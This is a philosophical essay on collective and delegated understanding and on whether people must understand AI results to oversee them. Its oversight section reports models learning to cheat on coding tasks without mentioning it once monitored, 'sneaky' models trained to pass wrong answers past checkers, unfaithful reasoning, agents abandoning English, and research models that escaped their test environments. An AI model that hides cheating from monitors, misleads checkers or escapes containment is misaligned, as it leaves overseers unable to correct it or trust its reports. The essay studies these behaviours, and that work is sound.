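The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists some of the things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He also doubts that he could ever follow the evidence for some, such as relativity, because he struggled with first-year calculus.

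Hardwig says that if he relied only on his own judgement, his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable. He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. Checking up on the experts doesn't restore his independence, because he has to ask other doctors whether a cardiologist is any good.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics article with 99 authors about charmed particles. One of the authors, William Bugg, told him that making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years. Around 50 physicists then put in perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places looked through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the article. All of them were experimentalists,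 so none could have made the changes to theory that the results might call for. Most theorists couldn't have run the experiment, and neither they nor the experimentalists could have built the equipment.

Hardwig offers two answers to the question of who knew that the article's result was true, and leaves readers to choose. On the first, a physicist can know it "vicariously", because she knows that her colleagues know their parts. On the second, no single person knows it, and the physicists can only say "We know". He thinks the second may be easier to accept, because it preserves the old idea that whoever knows something must understand it and have the evidence for it.

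Understanding is harder to have through someone else than knowledge is, as the child in the house fire shows. Hardwig himself imagines hearing from an eminent physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle while having no idea what a quark is. So if no single person grasps the whole charm experiment, either nobody understands it or the team as a whole does.

### What it takes for a group to understand

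A group has collective understanding when its members each grasp a part. The simplest account of group understanding rules this out, because it requires most or all of the members to understand the thing themselves, a condition the physics team would not meet.

The simple account also has trouble with groups whose members all understand. Suppose the five members of a committee each understand why the fish in a river died. Three trace the deaths to warm water from a factory, and two to a lack of oxygen. Both explanations are right, because warm water holds less oxygen, but nobody on the committee has connected them. It isn't clear what the committee as a whole understands.

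Heidari and Mohseni prefer the view that members of a group can share the work of grasping. They draw on the philosophers Kenneth Boyd and Federica Malfatti for the idea that a group can understand something no single member fully grasps, as long as the members depend on one another. Malfatti also emphasizes how much of this understanding people reach through teaching. Boyd warns that if no member has to grasp anything, group understanding becomes empty.

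In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives messages in Chinese, and follows a book of instructions to work out suitable replies. Searle thinks nobody there understands Chinese, however good the replies are. Some philosophers answer that the room as a whole, including the book, understands it. If they are right, a town could understand Chinese even if nobody in it knew any.

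The physics team is different because somebody grasps each step and somebody sees how the steps fit together, even though nobody grasps everything. In a simplified version, one physicist knows how many particles the beam delivered, and another knows how many charm events the photographs show. A third takes both numbers on trust but sees how to get the result from them.

In *Collective Understanding*, Sven Delarivière starts with a case that people would most readily accept as group understanding and asks how it differs from an unconvincing one. Drawing on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, he treats understanding as a matter of abilities, much as Hills does. On this view, a group might understand because its members can do together what none can do alone. The physics team, for example, could probably work out how a fault in the cameras would have changed the result, even if no single author could.

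Other philosophers are reluctant to take talk of group understanding literally. *Do Scientific Communities Understand?* defends a fictionalist account, on which talk of a community's understanding is a useful fiction. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, argues that when several people solve a problem together, there need not also be a group mind that solves it, even if none of them could have solved it alone. Similarly, when four people carry a piano, there is no fifth carrier. If these philosophers are right, people who leave a subject to "science" are leaving it to particular scientists.

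### Feeling that one understands because others do

People who rely on experts may also misjudge how much they themselves understand. The psychologists Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested this in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*. They gave volunteers short descriptions of invented phenomena, such as a glowing rock and a weather system that produces helium rain, without explaining how any of them worked. Volunteers rated their own understanding higher when told that scientists understood the phenomenon than when told that scientists did not.

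In Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016), participants rated their own understanding of a phenomenon on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, with 69 participants, the average was 2.42 when they were told that scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 when they were told that scientists didn't. In the second, with 106, some participants read that scientists understood it but had to keep the explanation secret for the government. The average was 1.93 when scientists were free to share what they knew, 1.77 when it was secret, and 1.63 when they didn't understand the phenomenon. So it seemed to matter whether people could get the explanation.

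Sloman and Rabb then tried to rule out two other interpretations, that people might have felt pressure to claim they understood, or might have been rating how easy the phenomenon was to understand. The effect was much the same whether the researchers described the phenomena as easy or hard. In the last experiment, with 257 participants, they reminded people that a description is not an explanation, and the average ratings of understanding still differed, at 2.10 and 1.90. These differences are small and near the bottom of the scale, and hardly anyone thought they fully understood the glowing rock.

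It is also unclear what caused the difference. Learning that experts understood might have raised people's ratings, or learning that they didn't might have lowered them. To find out, Fullerton, Sloman and Chan (2020), in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, ran a version with Chinese students and added descriptions that left out whether experts understood. The average rating was 2.88 when experts understood, 2.78 when students had no information, and 2.60 when experts did not understand. Learning that experts didn't understand lowered the ratings significantly, but learning that they did understand didn't significantly raise them. *The Contagious Sense of Understanding Effect* reports the same pattern in three further experiments with 1,080 participants.

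So people seem to feel that they understand less when they hear that experts are baffled. Perhaps they normally assume that somebody understands, so hearing it confirmed makes no difference. That assumption can be wrong. *Communities of Knowledge in Trouble* points out that a community can signal knowledge it doesn't have, and looks at the United States during COVID-19, when a new disease arrived at a time of intense political division. No participants in the experiments were told that a machine understood something, so the results don't show whether people would treat a machine's understanding like a scientist's.

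### Four communities that rely on a drug

Suppose a town relies on a drug that prevents a dangerous fever. There are at least four possibilities:

1. Each member grasps a part. A chemist understands how the drug blocks an enzyme, a biologist understands why the parasite that causes the fever dies without that enzyme, and a doctor understands how the parasite makes people ill.
2. One specialist grasps the whole explanation, and everybody else knows only that the drug works.
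3. Only a machine grasps it. The machine designed the drug and can work out how to change it if the parasite changes, but no person can.
4. Nothing grasps it. People found the drug by trying thousands of substances, and trials show that it works. Surgeons were in much this position with ether in 1846.

Whether the town understands why the drug works depends on the account:

| What the account requires | Each grasps a part | One specialist | Only a machine | Nothing |
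|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most members grasp the explanation | No | No | No | No |
| People share the grasp and depend on one another | Yes | Borderline | No | No |
| The community has the right abilities | Yes | Yes, with her help | Only if the machine is part of the community | No |

Even when each person grasps a part, the parts have to be connected. If the chemist, the biologist and the doctor never talk, a patient who asks whether another medicine would interfere with the drug may get no answer, even though the three together know enough to give one. Three strangers whose notes would add up to an explanation don't seem to understand the drug together. A team that can pass the patient's question from one person to the next is a much better candidate for shared understanding.

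The lone specialist is harder to classify. Heidari and Mohseni accept dependence on a human expert, because a member of the community still understands, and others can question that person and hold them to account. But they also want members to share that understanding and pass it on to new members. If the specialist dies without teaching anyone, nobody in the town will know why the drug works. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, put even more weight on communication, favouring a view on which understanding includes describing something so that other people can reconstruct it in their own minds. By that standard, a specialist who can't explain the drug to anyone hasn't made it intelligible to the town.

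Heidari and Mohseni object when only a machine grasps the explanation. They consider the counterargument that science loses understanding all the time, since few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. They reply that in the past the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, whereas AI can take over a task without leaving anyone who understands it. Hardwig's argument has a similar limit. He says that nobody can establish a claim just by finding out what others believe, so a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, but in the town it ends with a machine.

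Someone who thinks that understanding consists in abilities can argue that the town still understands the drug, because with its machine it can explain the drug and adapt it. But if no person or machine grasps the explanation, the town has only a verified finding. It can give people the drug and count how many fall ill, but if the parasite changes, it can only start trying substances again.

### Machines as members of the community

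Suppose the biologist retires, and the town replaces her with a machine that answers every question as well as she did. The chemist and the doctor get the same answers and improve the drug just as quickly. If the town understood the drug before, it seems arbitrary to say that it no longer does. But the town could then replace the chemist and the doctor too. Its abilities would never decline, yet by the end no person would grasp anything about the drug. Someone who accepts each replacement has to accept that the town still understands the drug. Unless the machines themselves can grasp it, this comes close to what Boyd warned about.

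Andy Clark and David Chalmers offer another argument for admitting machines. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), they claim that a person's mind can include things outside the body. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it does the job that memory does for other people. If they are right, an AI system that someone trusts and consults all day might be part of her understanding. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues similarly suggest asking whether an AI model and the person guiding it understand a logic problem as a unit, even if neither does alone.

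But understanding may be harder to store in a notebook than an address. If Otto copied out a proof he couldn't follow, he would have the words but still not understand the proof. An AI system can do more than a notebook, because it can apply an explanation to a new case. But the system then does the reasoning and its user learns only the result, so she seems more like someone with a clever friend than someone who understands. Ludwig also rejects arguments that a group has a mind because it does what a mind does. He says they are either invalid or circular. If he is right, the machine can give the town understanding only if the machine itself understands.

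Whether present AI systems understand anything depends partly on what understanding is. Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and is right 83 per cent of the time. The other uses Newton's formula, which ignores air resistance, and is right 76 per cent of the time. The first program understands falling objects better if understanding is measured by test scores, but the second does if understanding depends on what is inside a system, because its formula represents how distance depends on time. Some philosophers think a system must also have conscious experience or the right kind of history.

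Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar division. Behaviourists look mainly at what a system can do, and functionalists look at how its internal states work together. Others require grounding, where a system's symbols get their meaning from a connection to perception and action. Nguyen thinks people who disagree about whether present systems understand often agree about the evidence but differ over what understanding requires.

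The case for counting machines as members therefore depends on whether machines can understand, which people can reasonably dispute. A behaviourist may think that machines already understand some things that no person does. Someone who thinks that understanding requires experience, and that machines have none, will say that if only a machine can explain the drug, nothing in the town understands it.

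Heidari and Mohseni try to avoid this dispute. Even if AI systems understood the world and counted as members of the scientific community, they say, that would not give people the *human* understanding that science should aim at. Science serves human purposes, and they argue that understanding serves those purposes only when humans hold it. If it existed only in a machine and people couldn't learn it, the community couldn't share it among its members or pass it on to the next generation. They also say that present AI systems don't answer to professional norms and have no reputations to lose, although their developers can be held to account. But they don't rest their conclusion on this, because communities decide whom to admit and hold responsible, and have changed their minds about both.

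Heidari and Mohseni's reply works better for some human purposes than for others. A man who wants to be cured can be cured by a medicine that a machine designed and nobody understands. But if he wants to understand his illness, he can't leave that to the machine, just as he can't go for a walk by sending someone else. So the fact that science serves human purposes doesn't by itself show that humans must understand its results. Heidari and Mohseni need the further claim that people have reason to want understanding itself, or that people need it to keep control of what they rely on. They accept that the practical reasons for human understanding would matter less if people could confirm that AI shared their aims, but they think understanding's final value and its role in collective self-determination would matter just as much.

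### What people keep when they delegate

Understanding can still be useful to people who leave it to others or to machines. The drug prevents the fever whether a team, a specialist or a machine understands why it works, as long as the town can still get help when something changes. Someone who values understanding only for its results has no reason to prefer a human specialist to an equally reliable and available machine.

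Achievement doesn't transfer so easily. Each physicist on the charm experiment did some of the work and can claim a share of a joint achievement, but the townspeople who take the drug can't make that claim. Like Lackey's visitor to Chicago, they may deserve some credit for choosing whom to ask, or which AI system to use, but not for the understanding itself.

Understanding also seems hard to delegate if it is part of a good life. In Hurka's model, a neighbour's understanding adds nothing to a person's own total. Friendship is similar, since nobody can have friends on someone else's behalf. The woman on the plane may be glad that engineers understand the engines, but that doesn't mean she has the good of understanding them.

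If what matters is that humanity understands, as Nagel suggests, it may be enough for one specialist to understand a subject. Most people could then delegate without reducing what humanity understands. That understanding would be lost when the last person who had it died and only a machine was left. Even then, someone who counted machines as members of the community might say that the community had lost nothing. But this would be a strange way to meet Nagel's standard, since he was writing about people.

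A defender of delegation can fairly reply that people also gain understanding by delegating. Nobody has time to learn as much about engines, storms and medicines as the experts know. A biologist who leaves her statistics to software may understand less about statistics but much more about the pond she studies, and she might have understood less overall if she had done everything herself. This is a good reason to delegate some subjects, but it depends on her using the time she saves to understand something else, whether that is the pond or another subject.

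## The view that people must understand results in order to correct and govern them

A biologist who leaves her statistics to software gains time to study her pond, but she becomes less likely to notice when the software is wrong. If nobody else understands what the software does with her data, a mistake can go into her paper and from there into other people's work. Some writers value human understanding mainly because people need it to find faults in what they rely on and to decide what purposes those things should serve.

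On this view understanding is a means, and people can usually replace one means with a better one, as they replaced tables of logarithms with calculators. Defenders of the view therefore have to claim that no combination of tests, audits and other machines could do everything understanding does. Heidari and Mohseni argue that an AI system that is more accurate than people today may not stay accurate in new areas, and may not pursue people's goals. To find out, people need a check that doesn't rest wholly on the system itself. Heidari and Mohseni say this check needs humans who understand, until people can confirm the system's reliability and goals independently. Opponents think people already have independent ways to do this.

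### The result, the system and its goal

Suppose a hospital uses AI to design a rule for dosing gentamicin, an antibiotic for serious infections. A doctor may understand the rule well enough to explain why one patient should get less than another. An engineer may understand the system that produced the rule, including which patients' records it learned from. A manager may know what the developers trained the system to achieve, such as the fewest possible cases of kidney damage before patients go home.

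Any of them could lack knowledge that the others have. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) draws on the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that people can come to understand a phenomenon from a model without knowing every detail of its computation. They still need to know what the model's results mean and to have evidence that the results describe the phenomenon. So the doctor can probably do without most of the engineer's knowledge. The engineer could trace every calculation without knowing how gentamicin affects the kidneys.

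Even the engineer's understanding may have gaps. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that researchers can locate a pattern of activity inside a language model, alter it and measure the effect on the model's behaviour without knowing what the pattern represents. They suggest that some patterns may not correspond to any concept people have, though they accept that whether trained models contain such patterns is an open empirical question. If models do contain them, people who monitor a model for deception or harmful intent may miss something important because they have no category for it.

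The goal matters because a rule can serve the wrong goal well. If the developers counted only kidney damage that appeared before discharge, the system could score well by recommending doses too weak to clear the infection, and patients would come back ill a month later. This could happen even if the doctor saw exactly why the doses spare the kidneys and the engineer found no error in the calculations.

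### A dosing rule on a new ward

Gentamicin can damage the kidneys and hearing. The kidneys remove it from the blood, so patients with weak kidneys need less. Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by measuring creatinine, a waste product from muscle that the kidneys remove in much the same way. Suppose the AI's rule gives less gentamicin to patients with more creatinine in their blood. The hospital tries it on a thousand patients, and infections clear as often as before, with less kidney damage. Such a trial would expose many bad rules, including one that gave everybody too much.

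The hospital then starts using the rule on a ward for frail patients who have spent months in bed. Once levels in the blood have settled, two relations hold approximately:

$$\text{creatinine level} = \frac{\text{creatinine made per day}}{\text{blood cleared per day}}$$

$$\text{average gentamicin level} = \frac{\text{gentamicin given per day}}{\text{blood cleared per day}}$$

A patient who has lost half her muscle makes about half as much creatinine. If her kidneys also clear half as much blood as they should, the two changes cancel out and her creatinine level looks normal. Under the rule, she therefore gets a full dose. Her kidneys remove the drug at half the usual speed, and she ends up with twice the intended amount in her blood.

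A doctor who knows why creatinine tracks kidney function can foresee this before anyone on the ward gets a dose. She can also foresee the opposite mistake. Another antibiotic, trimethoprim, raises creatinine by blocking one of the ways it leaves the body, without changing how well the kidneys filter. Under the rule, a patient taking trimethoprim would get too little gentamicin because the raised creatinine would be mistaken for a sign of weak kidneys. No one could predict either problem from the results of the first thousand patients alone.

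Checking outcomes would probably reveal the overdoses eventually if the hospital looked at the frail patients separately, since the effect might hardly show in a hospital-wide average. But hearing loss from gentamicin is usually permanent, so the discovery would come too late for the first patients.

Someone who trusts checks can fairly reply that hospitals can measure gentamicin in the blood directly, and often do, which would catch both mistakes within a few days even if nobody could explain them. Still, pharmacologists knew to measure the drug in the blood because they understood that the harm depends on how much of it stays there. An AI system might have chosen the same test, but the hospital would then be relying on AI to decide how its own results should be checked.

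### Intellectual debt

The law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls the use of answers that nobody can explain "intellectual debt". *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) begins with modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake and whose leaflet states that its mechanism is unknown. Drug companies have long tried substances on mice and kept the ones that worked. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. Such a discovery is like a loan because people get the benefit before the explanation, which may come soon, a century later or never. Zittrain thinks that machine learning extends this approach beyond medicine to a seemingly unlimited number of fields.

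He compares it with technical debt, the engineers' term for the problems that hasty changes to a system cause later. In 2012 the Royal Bank of Scotland made a routine change to its payment software, and millions of customers couldn't withdraw money or make payments. One man spent a weekend in jail because he couldn't post bail. The trouble lasted for days while the bank tried to work out the cause. Zittrain's other example is the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing gave the aircraft larger engines that tended to push its nose up, then added software to push the nose back down. Boeing expected pilots to cope if the software acted on a faulty sensor reading, but had left the software out of their manual, and two of the aircraft crashed.

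Zittrain worries that people who don't know how something works can't easily predict how it will behave in unusual situations. In 2017 and 2018, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, but Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a model turtle that the classifier identified as a rifle from every angle. Zittrain says a system with some theory of whiskers and ears would be harder to fool, or would at least make mistakes more like people's. Image classifiers have improved since then, but anyone who has only a system's past record to go on still faces the same difficulty.

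Unexplained results also become harder to manage as they accumulate, because they can interact. Ten drugs with unknown mechanisms make 45 pairs that might interact badly, and a hundred make 4,950, not counting combinations of three. A pharmacologist who knows that the same liver enzyme breaks down two drugs can predict that they might interact. Without that knowledge, someone has to test the combination to find out.

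Computer programs can interact badly too. In 2011 the price of a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, rose above 23 million dollars on Amazon because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its price just below the first's, so the prices rose by roughly 27 per cent each round. Either rule would have been harmless alone. The biologist Michael Eisen found the cause by watching the prices for a few days and working out both rules.

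Heidari and Mohseni propose that papers disclose when they rely on a finding nobody can explain, and that scientists first try to explain the findings that would do the most harm if wrong or that many others rest on. Disclosure wouldn't reduce the reliance on unexplained findings, but it would show where that reliance was growing.

It can be worth using a result before anyone can explain it, as doctors did with aspirin until 1995. The risk is greater if people lose the ability to work out the explanation later. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, argues that theories people can interpret allow scientists to find errors and to know when a theory breaks down, and fears that institutions with good AI will train fewer of the experts who could correct it. Jeannot compares theories nobody can follow to the moves of a chess engine, which grandmasters trust because the engine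 wins. But trust without understanding is unusually easy to justify in chess, because the rules never change and every game has a clear result. On a hospital ward, the patients change and harm may appear years later.

### Checking without comprehension

One objection to this view is that people often control things they don't understand. Few voters could follow a central bank's forecasting model, but they can see that prices have doubled and vote out the government that chose the bank's governor. Jurors who know no chemistry can decide between two toxicologists because each has a reason to expose the weak points in the other's testimony. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) describes courts and science as the slow and costly institutions to which modern states give authority to decide the facts. If a court rules on which of two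 property deeds is valid, the buyer of the house can rely on the ruling without knowing any land law.

Scientists have also relied on processes they can't follow. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who coined the term "epistemic opacity", saw a likeness between neural networks and Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate an answer by running huge numbers of random cases. Physicists used some of these simulations even though nobody could in practice inspect them step by step. They could test a simulation on problems whose answers they already knew.

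People could oversee AI with similar methods. A proof checker, a program that confirms each step of a formal proof, can establish that a theorem holds even if nobody has followed the argument. Auditors can sample a company's transactions without knowing how it makes its products. People could also use one AI system to look for faults in another's work, much as voters learn of a government's failures from the opposition. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. According to Heidari and Mohseni, Ortmann argues that relying on AI requires only that people have established its reliability.

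This is a strong case, but each method can miss errors. A proof checker can't verify that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Rival systems may make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on similar data. For example, two dosing systems that had learned to treat creatinine as a direct measure of kidney function would make the same error about the frail patient.

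Auditors need access to AI companies' internal information. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for reporting this but says nobody outside them could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. Much of what an auditor would need, such as the results of tests on unreleased models, stays inside the companies.

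### Experiments with weaker judges

Several experiments have tested whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to a question about a story. The judges could read only short quotations from the story, which the debaters chose. Human judges picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent.

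These judges did well without knowing the whole story, but they could have understood it if someone had shown it to them. An overseer of advanced AI may have all the evidence and still be unable to follow it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested something closer to that situation in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. The results were mixed when the judge had the same information but was a weaker model.

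In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how well oversight works as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows. They rated models in four games with the Elo system used in chess, and considered an overseer 400 points below the system it supervised, a gap at which the stronger chess player should win about ten games in eleven. The overseer's estimated chance of success depended heavily on the task. It was about 52 per cent in debates but only 10 per cent in dealing with a hidden flaw in computer code.

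Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to assess. The researchers then added a smaller model as a checker. They rewarded a "helpful" model for correct solutions that the checker accepted, and a "sneaky" one for wrong solutions that it accepted. During training, people working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones. The helpful model also lost some accuracy. Clearer answers therefore help overseers who have some assurance that the answers aren't written to mislead them.

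Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which may give overseers some understanding of the system and its goal. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a weaker model caught much more cheating on programming tasks when it could read a stronger model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. But when they penalized the stronger model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in questions and measured how often models that used a hint acknowledged doing so in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

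Overseers must also be able to read what the models write. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* reports that some agents on Moltbook, a social media platform for AI agents launched in January 2026, stopped using English with one another. It adds that Moltbook has little to do with science so far.

In all these experiments, someone or something still had to understand part of the material. Khan's judges, for example, had to see whether a quotation supported a claim. Good checking methods seem to reduce how much an overseer must understand, sometimes to very little, and they work worst when she can't understand even that much.

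### Horvitz and West, and the European rules

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned in a 2026 editorial in *Science* that time is running short to make AI intelligible. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) quotes their fear that people will depend on systems they can "neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". Horvitz and West say this may happen without sustained efforts to keep AI intelligible, so they evidently think such efforts could still succeed.

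Horvitz and West also worry that human understanding of AI is shrinking while AI systems get better at modelling human fear, uncertainty and the need to belong, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up*. In Pettersen's account, they think that systems built to win engagement or approval could gradually weaken people's curiosity and scepticism. A person who uses a very agreeable system every day may become a worse judge of it. The dosing rule doesn't have this problem, because checking it against blood tests doesn't impair the doctor's judgement.

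Pettersen doesn't think that overseers must know every detail. It may be enough that they can find out such things as what a system was designed to optimize, what it can't know, and who is responsible if its advice does harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach, requiring developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and be able to override its output or stop it.

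Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require overseers to understand why a particular output is right. A nurse who knew only that nobody had tested a dosing rule on frail patients would know one of its limitations, and that would be reason enough to stop using it on a ward of such patients. The manufacturer could have told her this. But if the manufacturer hadn't thought of frail patients either, the hospital would need somebody who understood creatinine to recognize the problem.

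These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the requirements for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring and policing, will apply from 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices. The later date would probably apply to a dosing system.

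It may also be hard to give overseers the understanding that the law requires. Resnik and Hosseini (2025), in *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*, note that current explanations of AI may be too technical for laypeople, politicians and even scientists. Zhu and colleagues mention a further danger, that an institution will make someone responsible for a system they can't really control, and that person will take the blame when it fails. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". An overseer who didn't understand the dosing rule could easily end up in this position.

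### Contesting and deciding

Heidari and Mohseni have another argument that would still apply if every check worked perfectly. They say that a society governs its world only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and that people can't contest or correct what they don't understand. Suppose an AI system tells a town where to build a flood wall. The wall will protect the centre but let a poorer district flood about once in fifty years. If the town follows the advice without anyone there knowing this, the district's residents never get the chance to object.

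Heidari and Mohseni think people should decide which questions science pursues and what its findings mean for them, even if a good enough AI system would already have taken their objections into account. They compare this to an election. Even if a machine could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They welcome AI that proposes research priorities, but they want people to set the standards for judging the proposals, to have reasons for the ones they adopt, and to keep real authority to reject them.

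The comparison is persuasive about voting, but less so about understanding. An election has authority even when many voters know little about the issues. People can also contest many things without understanding how they work. The residents can object to a wall that leaves them outside it without knowing hydraulics, though they do need to know who will get flooded, how often, and what the alternatives are. Zhu and colleagues say that a materials scientist and a community representative can each understand a technology well enough for their own responsibilities without knowing the same things. They also think people would still need to understand priorities and trade-offs if AI produced and verified results more reliably than any human could.

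So self-government seems to require less understanding than science does, but in many more people. But technical and political questions are hard to separate. The estimate of one flood in fifty years may assume that future rainfall will be like the last century's, and somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough when a mistake could drown people. Heidari and Mohseni make the same point about scientific methods in general, and conclude that experts and the public sometimes have to decide jointly. The residents would then need at least a few people who answer to them and understand floods.

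A person who cares only about results can say that understanding is still just a means, in this case to self-government. But an oracle couldn't replace it the way a blood test might replace a doctor's knowledge of creatinine. If deciding for oneself includes understanding the reasons for and against, a machine can't do that part for anyone, however accurate it is. The disagreement is then about whether it matters that the town decides for itself. Someone who thinks it matters only because towns usually know their own interests best would let the oracle place the wall.

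## Whether understanding can be received from a machine

The oracle never gives reasons, but current AI systems give them to anyone who asks. The town could ask its system why the flood wall should stop short of the poorer district, and keep asking until the residents could follow the answer. If people can come to understand things this way, machines that supply more answers could also help people understand more. If they can't, a resident who reads the explanation may be like the child in the house fire, able to repeat the reasons without understanding them.

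### Telling and teaching

If a local tells a visitor that the last bus leaves at eleven, the visitor now knows when it leaves. Hills and Zagzebski both deny that people can pass on understanding so simply. Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why.

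The friend could add that farming makes animals suffer. Eleanor might accept this on trust too, and still be unable to say whether the same reason counts against eating eggs, or against eating an animal that died of old age. Accepting a true sentence doesn't give anyone the abilities on Hills's list. Zagzebski allows that a good teacher can recreate the conditions in which people come to understand something, but the teacher then has to hope that the student will understand it too.

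Boyd thinks telling someone is sometimes enough to make them understand, because some understanding is easy. It may be easy for everyone, or only for a particular person because of what she already knows. The gardener whose son told him about the slugs understood at once why his lettuces were failing. A mathematician may understand a theorem from a one-line hint that wouldn't help a beginner. Hills could reply that the gardener drew on what he already knew about slugs. But the visitor also has to know what a bus is before she can learn when the last one leaves, so the difference between passing on knowledge and passing on understanding may be one of degree.

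Malfatti argues that a speaker can help listeners understand something she doesn't understand herself, as long as a good theory or some other representation carries the content. For example, a teacher who has never grasped natural selection could read out a well-written chapter on it, and some of the pupils might grasp it. If Malfatti is right, people could gain understanding from an AI system even if the system understands nothing.

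Hills and Zagzebski deny that a hearer can come to understand by accepting what she hears, and Boyd replies that sometimes she needs to do very little else. But all of them can accept a middle view, that an explanation helps when the hearer does some of the work, such as filling in a missing step or applying the explanation to a new case. Some evidence for this comes from a 1994 study in which Michelene Chi and colleagues had schoolchildren read a text about blood circulation. Children who had to explain each line to themselves learned more than children who read the text twice.

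People can also misapply an explanation they are given. *Transferable XAI* (2026) notes that carrying an explanation over to a new setting takes abstraction and motivation, and that people who carry over too much of it misunderstand the new setting. They may not notice, because an explanation can feel clear to someone who can't use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who thought she understood a subject until she saw her grade. So the best evidence about machine explanations comes from studies that test what people can do after receiving them.

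### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

People could learn the most from a machine if it had ideas that no person had thought of. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could find many human chess concepts in its neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the network for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

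AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Before it moves, the program also explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers took the continuation that it rated best and compared it with an inferior one. They then looked for a second list of numbers, *v*, that satisfied

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \text{ up to } T.$$

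Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's list for the position *t* moves into the better continuation, $z_t^{-}$ is its list for the same point in the worse one, and *T* is the number of moves compared. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. So *v* measures something the better plan has at least as much of at every step, such as active pieces. If the point of a plan was to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also favoured a *v* made up mostly of zeros, to keep out irrelevant information.

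Many of the candidates were familiar ideas, or applied to only one position. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of the program disagreed about the best move. They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier version, training it on some positions that illustrated the concept and testing it on others. Before training, this version picked the same move as the full program in less than a fifth of those positions. The teaching test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Next, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining *v* from patterns in human games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and kept only those that AlphaZero's patterns reproduced better. That eliminated 27.1 per cent of the rest, so about 17 in every thousand candidates survived both stages.

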